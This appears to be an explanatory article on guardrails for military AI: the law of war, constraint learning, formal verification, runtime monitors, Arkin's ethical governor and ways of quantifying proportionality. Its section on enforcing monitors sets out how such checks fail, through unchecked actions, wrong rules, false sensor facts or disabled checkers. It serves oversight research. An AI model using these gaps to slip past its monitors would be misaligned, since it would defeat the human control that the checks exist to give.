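# Constraint learning, formal verification and runtime monitoring as ethical guardrails for military AI

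## What military AI must obey, and three ways to hold it to that

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find targets, steer weapons, defend ships and bases, and draft plans. Those who use these systems in war must obey the law of war, the orders of higher commanders, and any further ethical limits their government sets. Engineers have proposed three ways to keep the systems within those limits: training them to respect the limits (constraint learning), proving mathematically that their design respects them (formal verification), and watching them in operation and stopping them when they are about to break a limit (runtime monitoring). How well each method can work depends on the limit, since some concern a position on a map and others require a judgment on which experienced lawyers disagree.

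### The law of war and rules of engagement

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, comes from custom and from treaties, chiefly the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocol I of 1977. The United States signed the Protocol but has not ratified it, though it accepts much of its content as customary law. Three duties apply to every attack.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects such as homes and schools. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a house can become a military objective if the enemy uses it as a command post. Under the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one.

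Precaution applies before and during an attack. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is hard to meet with a weapon that flies for an hour after launch with no radio link, because nobody can call it back.

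Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker can expect incidental civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what the attacker expected, not on the outcome. No treaty sets a numerical threshold for "excessive". In the Galić case of 2003, judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected.

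Nobody may attack a person who is in enemy hands, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is defenceless because of wounds or sickness, so long as that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Hospitals are also protected unless someone uses them for acts harmful to the enemy outside their medical work, and even then the attacker must normally give a warning and time to comply.

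Military AI must also follow rules of engagement, which are orders from a military authority that set when and how forces may use force. They are often stricter than the law. A commander might demand visual identification before any shot, require a general's approval for strikes near a religious site, or ban all fire in a border strip to avoid drawing a neighbouring country into the war. Militaries keep most of these rules secret and revise them as a campaign develops, so a machine that must follow them needs limits that staff can change quickly, without retraining or redesigning it.

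All of these duties fall on states and people, since a drone cannot commit a war crime or stand trial for one. When engineers say a system "complies" with the law, they mean that its behaviour lets the people who use it meet their own obligations. Under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, commanders likewise remain responsible for adherence to the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tool they use, according to Bloomberg News, which reviewed the unpublished text.

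### Which systems are at issue

The term "AI-enabled military system" covers a wide range of systems. Defensive guns such as the US Navy's Phalanx detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by themselves because a sailor would be too slow. Some munitions search for their own targets, such as the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area and dives on radar transmitters. Armed drones range from aircraft that a pilot steers throughout to aircraft that find and follow a target alone. In a swarm, a group of drones divide the work among themselves, so a limit may have to apply to the group as well as to each aircraft.

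The remaining kinds of military AI do not fire weapons. Target-recommendation software sifts images and intercepted signals and proposes targets to a person. Staff agents are language models, the technology behind chatbots, that have access to military databases and planning tools and summarise intelligence or draft orders. In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said his department was building a network of AI agents to give commanders faster access to information, according to Bloomberg News. Anthropic, which has fallen out with the Pentagon over fully autonomous weapons, provides its models to the department's classified networks, including for operations in Iran.

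Lawyers and diplomats have focused mostly on weapons that act alone, and have struggled to define them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, attributed this to the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons". States came closer to one on 4 September 2026, when a UN expert group in Geneva adopted a description by consensus. It covers one or more weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

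The legal scholar Sari (2026), in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sees two problems with that wording. First, "operating together" is looser than the requirement in earlier drafts that the components be functionally integrated, which tied them to the operation of the weapon. In a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, the part that identifies a target may change from one engagement to the next, so nobody can say in advance exactly which equipment makes up the weapon. Second, the text covers combinations based on what they are capable of doing. Read literally, it could include a sensor or a piece of software that merely might supply data to an autonomous weapon, and states might then have to put that software through the legal review that the Protocol requires for new weapons.

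Target-recommendation software seems to fall outside the UN description if a person examines and approves each target, but it is arguably part of the weapon if it passes its output straight to a launcher. The code may be identical in both cases, which is a good reason to examine the constraints on such software whether or not diplomats would call it a weapon.

### Where US policy and the UN talks stand

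The main US text on autonomous weapons is the January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Designers must build such weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever force is used, and autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons are reviewed to check this. The phrase leaves open how much judgment is appropriate and when a person must exercise it, so an engineer cannot turn it into a test. The directive is far more concrete about time and place. A system must complete its engagements within a period and a geographic area that match the intentions of its commander and operator, and if it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator for more input.

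Targeting doctrine has since moved toward more autonomy. Bloomberg News reported that the Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without public disclosure, and that a new chapter on the future of targeting envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them in current practice. The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. Yet the same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The two accounts are compatible if the new chapter describes a future the Pentagon is preparing for and the official was describing present practice.

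In a June 2026 memorandum, President Donald Trump ordered an update to the directive to account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities, AP reported. Bloomberg News gave the deadline as 90 days, which ran out in September. As of early December 2026, it was unconfirmed whether the Pentagon had issued the new text, so the 2023 version is the latest one whose content is public. The organisation around the directive is also changing quickly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for its initial operational capability, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

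International rules are further off. The UN expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that states have used to restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its September report also affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But the report is non-binding, and states weakened it in the final hours. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, which may affect its account of who weakened what. The deletions still matter here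 because engineers would try to demonstrate those properties with a proof or a monitor's log.

In November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, according to AFP's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference decides by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. The conference's president told reporters that some delegations would not accept even the word "negotiate" in the mandate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous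 weapons and those that directly target people, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

A dedicated treaty is therefore unlikely before 2028, if one comes at all. Until then, anyone writing limits for a military system has to draw them from the existing law of war, national policy and rules of engagement.

### A drone and four rules

One case makes these limits easier to compare. An armed drone patrols a stretch of country for several hours and looks for enemy military vehicles. Before take-off an operator sets the area, the time window and the type of target. The drone may lose its radio link, and it can release a weapon when it finds a match. Four rules apply to it:

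- The area rule: fire only inside the assigned area and time window.
- The hospital rule: release no weapon that would damage a listed hospital.
- The surrender rule: never attack someone who is surrendering or wounded.
- The proportionality rule: never cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

Each rule is a constraint, a limit stated so that someone can judge whether an action breaks it. Each also depends on predicates, yes-or-no statements about the world such as "this building is a hospital". The rules are ordered from easiest to hardest to check, and the difference in difficulty comes almost entirely from their predicates.

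For the area rule, the drone needs its own position, a clock and an estimate of where the weapon will land. A computer can compare these with a boundary in a fraction of a second. The drone can still break the rule, for instance when the enemy jams satellite navigation or a truck drives out of the area while the missile is in the air, but everyone agrees on what a breach would be. UN experts recommended limits of this kind in 2023, concluding that states should restrict target types and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

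The hospital rule is also geometric, but it needs two more inputs, the weapon's damage radius and a list of hospitals. People compile the list beforehand, so the drone never has to recognise a hospital from the air. However, the rule does not protect a field hospital that opened yesterday, though the law fully does. The rule is also stricter than the law in some ways, since it forbids even incidental damage and makes no exception for a hospital that the enemy misuses. Lives depend on the quality of such records. In 2026 the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside an Iranian naval base in Minab. Bloomberg News, which reported the toll, also reported that some targeting experts hope software could check planned targets against public maps and flag anomalies for a person to review.

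A list cannot help with surrender, because the drone has to infer from its sensors what a person intends, or whether that person can still fight. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, argued in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that current technology cannot read contextual signals as a human does, and that the risk of misidentification is "incredibly high". Drones that hunt only vehicles face the same difficulty, because a vehicle's crew may climb out with raised hands or lie wounded beside the wreck. The law requires a clear expression of surrender, which helps a little, but a gesture that a soldier would recognise at fifty metres may take up only a few pixels in the image from a camera three thousand metres away.

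Judging proportionality takes more than perception. The drone would need to forecast how many civilians the attack will harm and estimate what destroying this vehicle is worth, which depends on the commander's plans. A truck with bridging equipment matters far more the day before a river crossing than the day after. The drone would then have to weigh the civilian harm against the military value, though the two have no common unit. A commander can simplify the task by setting a ceiling on expected civilian casualties, which a machine can check. But an attack can stay under the ceiling and still be disproportionate if the target is worth very little.

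### Three approaches

Constraint learning happens before the drone flies a mission. Engineers train the software, usually in simulation, to find vehicles while respecting limits. They may give it the limits directly, for example by penalising every shot that lands outside the permitted area, or have it infer them from human feedback or from examples of permitted and forbidden attacks. Training can teach limits that nobody knows how to write down, such as what a surrender looks like. However, it produces only a tendency to respect them, and software that behaved well in training may still breach them in circumstances that the training never included.

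With formal verification, engineers write a mathematical model of the drone and its surroundings, and write the constraints as a specification precise enough for a machine to check. They then prove that the model satisfies the specification. For the area rule, the proof might show that the software never releases a weapon that lands outside the boundary, as long as the position error stays below ten metres and the wind below a certain speed. Unlike testing, the proof covers every case in the model, including ones nobody thought to try. But it is only a proof about the model, so it no longer applies if the wind is stronger than the model assumes.

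Runtime monitoring leaves the drone's software as it is and adds a checker, usually a much simpler program, that compares behaviour with the specification during the mission. Some monitors only raise an alarm or keep a record. An enforcing monitor can block an action before it takes effect and substitute a fallback, such as holding fire, flying home or asking an operator. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed such a component for armed robots in 2009 and called it an ethical governor. A monitor does not depend on the software it checks behaving well, so it suits neural networks whose inner workings nobody fully understands. But it does depend on its own predicates, and if the sensors cannot tell a surrendering soldier from a fighting one, the monitor cannot either. Blocking an action can also be dangerous. If the patrolling drone holds fire, it usually just misses a target, but if a ship's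 gun holds fire against an incoming missile, the crew may die.

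## What counts as a guarantee

All three approaches lead engineers to make a claim about how the drone will behave, such as that it will never fire outside its assigned area. Such a claim is a guarantee, and it has four parts. The property is the constraint that should hold. The model is the description of the drone and its surroundings that the engineers used to establish the property. The assumptions are what must be true of the real world for the model to fit it. The strength is whether the property holds in every case, with a stated probability, or on average.

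In the proof sketched above, the property is the area rule, the model consists of the release software and the equations for the drone's flight and the weapon's fall, and the assumptions are the limits on position error and wind. The claim has full strength because it covers every case that fits the model and assumptions. If the enemy feeds the drone false satellite signals that put its position estimate off by 200 metres, more than the proof assumes, the proof is still mathematically correct, but the weapon may land in the next village. A commander who hears only that the area rule "is proven" cannot foresee this.

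### Software, outcomes and lawfulness

A guarantee can concern the software, the physical outcome, or the lawfulness of that outcome. For the area rule, a guarantee about the software might be that the program never sends a release command when it computes an impact point outside the boundary. A guarantee about the physical outcome would be that no weapon lands outside the boundary. To derive the second from the first, engineers need facts about sensors, wind and the release mechanism, which are not in the code.

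In a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli pointed out that software does not wear out as hardware does, so a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. But its inputs arrive unpredictably, and a flaw shows up only when one of them triggers it. Engineers can therefore sensibly state a failure probability even for a program that always gives the same output for the same input.

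Whether the outcome is lawful is a separate matter. A weapon can land well inside the area and kill someone who is surrendering. An unexpected gust may also carry a weapon over the boundary without anyone breaking the law of war, because the law judges what the attacker could reasonably have expected. Proofs can cover software and models of physical outcomes, but they cover lawfulness only as far as the property being proved captures the law.

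### How strong the claim is

The strongest guarantee is a proof that covers every case in a model. There can be infinitely many cases, such as all positions, headings and wind speeds up to a limit.

A probabilistic claim allows exceptions at a stated rate. If the rate comes from testing, the claim needs two numbers, for example "at most 1% of weapon releases break the area rule, with 95% confidence". The 1% is the upper bound on the drone's violation rate, and the 95% is how often the testing method gives a correct bound. This form suits software whose behaviour varies from run to run. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) discusses similar contracts for AI agents. Nobody can promise that such an agent will comply every time, so the contract requires it to comply with at least a stated probability.

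A limit on the average, which many training methods aim for, is weaker. An average of one breach per hundred missions allows ten breaches in one mission if the other 999 are clean. That would be fine for a limit on fuel use, but it is much less reassuring for the hospital rule, because the commander most wants to rule out the one terrible mission.

Finally, a manufacturer may offer a clean record, such as 300 engagements without a breach. This supports a claim about future engagements only if the record also states the conditions of the past ones and how a breach would have been detected.

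### Never doing wrong and eventually doing right

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties from liveness properties, following Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). A safety property is a claim that something will not happen, and a liveness property is a claim that something eventually will. In this technical sense, "safety" covers any forbidden event, harmful or not. A system breaks a safety property at an identifiable moment, and nothing it does later can undo the breach.

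All four test rules are safety properties. "The drone eventually reports every engagement to its operator" is a liveness property, and no observer can catch the drone breaking it, because the report might still arrive. Engineers usually solve this by adding a deadline. "The drone reports within sixty seconds" is a safety property, because the drone has broken it once sixty seconds pass without a report. The Pentagon directive's requirement that a weapon finish its engagements within a set period has the same form, so a monitor with a clock can check it. The legal duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful also needs a deadline, because the attack can't be cancelled after the missile lands.

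A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the software newsletter Computer Things notes. A drone that never leaves its hangar, for example, obeys all four rules. Proof that a drone never breaks them is therefore of little use to a commander without evidence that it also finds and attacks the targets it should.

### What 300 clean runs support

Suppose that evaluators put the drone through n engagements and see no breach. If p is the true probability of a breach in one engagement, the chance of n clean engagements in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance equal to 5%:

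(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers use the same formula for small trials in which no patient suffers a side effect, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains. With 300 clean engagements the bound is 1%, because a drone with a breach rate above 1% would produce such a streak less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular drone's rate is below 1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what else people know about the drone.

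| Breach rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Engagements needed with no breach | Engagements needed with one breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

Even a breach rate of 1 in 10,000 engagements may be too high. A force that fights 1,000 drone engagements at that rate has roughly a 10% chance of at least one breach.

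Testing can't practically establish much lower failure rates. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than American drivers, who were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night. Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. If it failed at exactly that rate, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure. They also found that extrapolating from how fast a program improves as programmers fix its bugs saved nowhere near enough time.

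A simulator can run 30,000 engagements cheaply, but the bound then applies only to the simulated drone. Whether live or simulated, the trials must also be independent and drawn from the conditions the drone will meet in war. Three hundred runs over the same desert range in clear weather are very weak evidence of how it will perform over a town in fog. Independence is a particular problem for AI agents that work in many steps. Richard and colleagues explain that an early variation in a run carries forward into every later step, and that correlated errors can make the uncertainty look smaller than it is. An agent that keeps a memory may also change between tests.

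Evaluators must also be able to recognise a breach. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a report of none. If evaluators notice only half of the breaches, 300 apparently clean engagements support a bound of 2% on the breach rate, not 1%. Breaches of the area rule are easy to spot because the crater is outside the permitted area. Evaluators can test the surrender rule with actors, so they know who is surrendering, though actors probably surrender more clearly than frightened soldiers. Experts may disagree about whether a strike breached the proportionality rule, and then there is no agreed count to put into the formula.

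One could object that all this treats the drone as a black box, when engineers usually know a good deal about how they built it. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* made this objection to the RAND calculation, and argued that confidence after failure-free operation depends heavily on the confidence people could justify beforehand. Suppose the drone's software either has no flaw or has one that causes a breach in 1% of engagements. If engineers had good reason to put the chance of no flaw at 50%, then 300 engagements without a breach raise it to 95%. If they could only justify 10%, the same tests raise it to 69%. Careful design and proof can therefore justify more confidence after the same tests. But an unfounded high starting figure also raises the result, so evaluators need to see the reasons behind it.

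### If every action passes a legal check

An enforcing monitor that checks a machine's every action against the law guarantees lawful conduct only if four conditions hold.

1. Every action the drone takes goes through the check.
2. The rule in the checker matches the law.
3. The facts that the checker uses are true.
4. Whenever the checker refuses an action, the drone has a lawful alternative.

Without complete coverage, harm can come through an action that isn't checked. If the checker examines every weapon release but the drone can also send coordinates to an artillery battery, the battery may shell a school without the drone releasing anything. Richard and colleagues propose a more modest aim for staff agents, checking high-consequence actions before the agent commits to them. This is more practical, but somebody has to identify those actions correctly in advance, and sending coordinates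 might look like routine messaging.

A checker with the wrong rule will reliably approve the wrong actions, for example if its list of hospitals is out of date or it only enforces a limit on casualties. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) use the term "semantic gap" for a difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. They trace such gaps partly to machines taking over decisions that depend on human intuition or ethical judgement, and proportionality fits that description. Planners also have duties before take-off, such as choosing the weapon, that no check on the drone's own actions can cover.

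A system can apply a correct rule to wrong facts. Rueß and Burton mention lens flare that distorts a video image and manhole covers that cause false radar reflections. These errors happen by accident in civilian traffic, but an enemy will cause errors on purpose, for instance by jamming satellite navigation.

The need for a lawful alternative is the easiest condition to overlook. For an automatic emergency brake, Rueß and Burton define safety as an invariant, a condition that always stays true. If the car starts in a known safe state, braking leads only to other safe states. The equivalent for the drone is that it always has at least one permitted action that leads to a situation where another permitted action is available. Before launch this is usually easy, since the drone can hold fire. After launch it may be impossible. If a bus pulls up beside the target and the missile can only continue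 or fall on houses short of the target, the checker can reject both options, but this has no effect. Handing the decision to a person often fails too, because there is less time than a person needs to react. A ship's gun can lawfully hold fire, but doing so may get the crew killed, so the crew has a strong reason to switch the checker off and leave the gun's actions unchecked.

In practice each condition will hold only most of the time, and the failure rates add up. If 1 engagement in 10,000 bypasses the checker, the rule gives the wrong answer in 1 in 1,000, the drone has a relevant fact wrong in 1 in 100, and a lawful alternative always exists, then up to 1.11% of engagements could end unlawfully. Proving that nothing bypasses the checker would lower this figure to 1.10%, while halving the errors of fact would lower it to 0.61%. These numbers are invented, but with real ones too, proving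 that one condition always holds would reduce the total only slightly if another condition fails much more often.

### Assurance cases

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power set out this kind of reasoning in an assurance case, which consists of claims about the system, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. The international standard for assurance cases also requires explicit assumptions, according to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022).

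For the area rule, the main claim might be that the drone will not strike outside its boundary during a given campaign. Engineers would split this into narrower claims, such as that the release software is correct and that position error stays below ten metres. They could support the software claim with a proof and the position claim with flight tests under jamming. They would then have to explain why jamming on a test range resembles what the enemy will do. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) defines an assumption as a claim asserted without justification, and describes arguments as deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative. One case can therefore combine a proof, a 3/n bound and a lawyer's reasoning, as long as it labels each one correctly.

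Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the weak link for AI agents is the argument connecting test results to use in the field, because the results can meet every procedural requirement without anyone having shown that they hold there.

The Pentagon's AI office has worked on a version for the US military. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose that every AI system should have a case for one overall claim, that within its "defined scope" it will achieve its intended outcomes without "unacceptable risks". They accept that no system is free of risk, so officials must decide how much is acceptable, which no amount of test data can settle.

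*Fair by design* (2024) extends assurance cases from safety to ethics. It breaks the claim that medical decision software is fair into narrower ones, such as that the software does not discriminate against marginalised groups of patients. Lawyers and engineers could try the same with proportionality. Choosing the narrower claims would itself be an ethical judgment, but a written case would at least let critics find and dispute it.

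An assurance case can also go out of date. Kapusta and colleagues call for new validation at intervals or after particular events, because the software and its surroundings change once a system is in service. For the patrolling drone, such events would include a software update, a new type of enemy jammer, or a move from open country to a town.

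## Turning the law of war into rules a machine can check

Proofs and monitors that enforce rules both depend on people rewriting the law of war and the rules of engagement as constraints a program can evaluate. Some duties change little when rewritten this way. For others, engineers have coded substitutes, and people have long disputed whether any substitute is adequate.

### Bright lines and standards

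Lawyers distinguish bright-line rules from standards. Anyone who knows the facts can apply a bright-line rule without judgment. For example, checking compliance with a ban on firing north of a river after 18:00 takes only a map and a clock. A standard contains an evaluative word, such as "excessive", "feasible" or "reasonable", and people who agree on every fact can still disagree about what it requires. The area and hospital rules are bright lines, and the proportionality rule is a standard. The surrender rule falls in between. Whether someone is surrendering is a question of fact, but the law doesn't define surrender in terms of anything a camera measures.

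*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents through contracts, makes a similar division. A rule engine handles threshold checks, scope boundaries, access permissions and value ceilings, and always returns the same result for the same input. Standards for whether an agent's judgment was reasonable, or within the spirit of its mandate, stay in ordinary language.

Rules of engagement often mix conditions a program can check with conditions that require judgement. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists ten rules for a language model that plans missions at a security checkpoint. One forbids pursuit outside the perimeter without authorisation, which a program can check against a map and a record of approvals. Another forbids lethal or violent force unless sensor evidence confirms "hostile intent". A sensor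 can record that a car is speeding, but not what its driver intends. If intent is ambiguous, the planner must fall back on defensive monitoring, so it must also judge whether intent is ambiguous. The framework uses a language model as a judge to check decisions against the rules. This avoids having to translate the rules into a form a program can check, but the verdict then depends on how the judging model interprets them, and no lawyer can inspect that interpretation in advance.

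### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Rules written for a machine need a way to express duties. Deontic logic provides one with three operators, and any one of them is enough to define the others. If O(a) means "the drone must do a", then:

F(a) = O(not a), so a prohibition is an obligation not to act

P(a) = not F(a), so a permission is the absence of a prohibition

*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents executable rules that produce such verdicts. Its example is an agent called Fluffy. At night, with a person 80 metres away, the program returns an obligation to stop and a permission to use a taser. With the person 150 metres away, it returns neither. Fluffy must also stay within 200 metres of home, and the program reports a violation at 250 metres. The rules never oblige Fluffy to use the taser, which is important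 for armed machines because a machine that is only permitted to fire can still hold fire.

Obligations can also conflict. If a commander orders a drone to attack every enemy convoy, and the law forbids attacking one of them because of its location, the drone can't satisfy both. Engineers have to specify which duty takes priority, and under the law of war a prohibition overrides an order. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, reports that even simple contradictions made it hard to guarantee the behaviour of an early logic-based governor.

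### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin built his ethical governor at Georgia Tech with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that controls a robot and the hardware that carries out its commands, and every lethal action has to pass through it. Arkin's final report to the US Army Research Office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes a larger architecture with three further parts: behaviours designed with ethical limits from the start, an emotion-like mechanism that adapts the robot after it has acted unethically, and a tool that advises operators of their responsibility for deploying the robot.

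The governor stores each constraint as a record of its type (prohibition or obligation), its origin in the law of war or the rules of engagement, and whether it is active on this mission. The record also holds a short and a full description in English, a classification that sets the order in which the governor applies constraints, and a logical form. For example, the record protecting cultural property has the logical form "target identified AND target close to a cultural landmark". The governor evaluates only the logical form, and uses the English text to explain to an operator why it refused an attack.

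The design stores constraints from the law of war in long-term memory and calls for two-key permission to change them. It stores each mission's rules of engagement in short-term memory. This separation suits militaries because staff can replace the rules for each operation without changing the legal constraints.

The governor also needs facts from the robot's perception software, which gives each possible target a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a degree of certainty. Before the mission, people set a certainty threshold for each class. If the threshold for combatants is 95% and the software is only 80% certain, the robot is not allowed to attack, though it could move to get a better view. The governor turns this and other information into statements such as "target is inside the kill zone" and recomputes them each time the control software proposes an action.

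An attack goes ahead only if it passes these checks in order:

1. Someone has authorised lethal force, military necessity exists, and a person has accepted responsibility.
2. Certainty about the target reaches the mission's threshold.
3. No active prohibition is true.
4. At least one active obligation is true.
5. Some weapon and release position keep collateral damage acceptable.

If a check fails, the governor suppresses the attack and reports the responsible constraint to the planning software. If the check failed because the target has surrendered or is wounded, the algorithm calls for friendly forces to take a prisoner. Under check 4, the governor fires only when the rules of engagement require it, which is stricter than the law, since the law allows soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not require them to.

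Check 5 is the governor's version of proportionality. It starts with the weapon most effective against the target and searches for release positions that would neutralise the target without breaking a prohibition. For each position it estimates the "carnage", which combines structural damage with civilian, enemy and friendly casualties, and it keeps the position with the lowest estimate. If that estimate is too high, or no position is permissible, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

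A table determines what is too high:

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage the governor accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

Arkin and his colleagues called these values purely hypothetical, but the last row shows a problem with this kind of table. A target at level 5 passes however many civilians the attack would kill, because "high" has no upper limit, whereas the law can forbid an attack on even the most valuable target. Someone also has to decide where "low" ends and "medium" begins.

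### Two simulated attacks

The team tested the governor on a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. They programmed the control software to attack any enemy it identified, so that the governor would have something to restrain. Both attacks took place inside designated kill zones, against targets at necessity level 2.

In the first simulation, the drone found a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The control software ordered an attack. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applied and the governor blocked the attack.

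In the second, an enemy convoy was near a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out the attack as a whole, and an obligation to engage enemy convoys applied, so the governor began its search. It had to leave both buildings undamaged, so it rejected a release position from which a GBU-12 bomb would have damaged the hospital. It then accepted a position that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi.

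The order of the search contributed to that result. The governor started with the most effective weapon and stopped at the first one that had an acceptable position. In the team's invented weapon data, a GBU-12 had a 90% chance of success against a small convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire had a 20% chance and a radius of 20 feet, so it would probably have spared the taxi and failed to stop the convoy. Choosing between them requires a legal judgment about which precautions are feasible, and here the search order determined the choice.

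These simulations show that the mechanism can block one attack and reshape another, but not how often it would make mistakes, because the team measured no error rates. The team also stated a major assumption, that robots will be able to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones accurately despite the confusion of battle. Whether real recognition software can do this in unfamiliar conditions is a separate problem, and the governor would act on any errors the software made.

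### The four rules as formulas

Each of the four test rules can take the form of a prohibition on releasing a weapon.

Under the area rule, the drone may release a weapon only if the predicted impact point, plus a margin for error, lies inside the area and the impact falls within the time window. To complete the translation, the drafter needs a commander to settle a few details, such as whether a missile released at 17:59 that lands at 18:01 breaks an 18:00 deadline.

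For the hospital rule, the drone must not release unless, for every hospital h on the list:

distance(impact, h) > weapon radius + margin

The drafter must choose a radius, and that choice determines whom the rule protects. The governor's data gave the GBU-12 a radius of 500 feet for structural damage and 2,000 feet for civilian casualties, and its hospital check used the shorter one. A strike that left the hospital standing but killed patients in its garden could therefore pass the check.

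The surrender rule forbids the drone to release its weapon if anyone in the danger area is surrendering or wounded. "Surrendering" has no formula, so engineers must use a score from image-recognition software instead, and they can write the rule in two ways. Suppose the software gives a 60% chance that a man beside a truck is surrendering. Under the rule "hold fire if at least 90% sure that someone is surrendering", the drone may shoot him. Under "fire only if at least 90% sure that nobody is surrendering", it may not. The second rule is closer to the Protocol's instruction to treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian. The governor's prohibitions resemble the first, because they block an attack only when the evidence shows that they apply, so an attack may go ahead if the sensors miss a surrender.

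The proportionality rule can be written as "the drone must not release a weapon if harm is excessive relative to advantage", but a machine cannot check this until someone replaces "excessive" with something a program can compute.

### Putting proportionality into numbers

Arkin used a table for this, and a group of legal and computer scholars in the Netherlands has proposed a ratio. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, started from the targeting cycle, the sequence of steps that NATO commanders follow from setting goals to assessing a strike. They worked out which legal tests apply at each step and wrote three of them as formulas. For proportionality, an attack is legal if

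expected incidental harm ÷ expected military advantage ≤ p

where p is the limit beyond which harm is excessive. Suppose p is 0.5 and a truck with bridging equipment scores 10 for advantage on the day before a river crossing. If the expected harm scores 4, the ratio is 0.4 and the attack passes. After the crossing the truck might score only 5, and the same harm gives 0.8, so the attack fails.

A further formula covers the duty to choose the least harmful of several targets that offer a similar advantage. Another covers the duty to minimise harm, and selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. This reading of the law is debatable, because a more destructive weapon can have a lower ratio if it is more likely to succeed.

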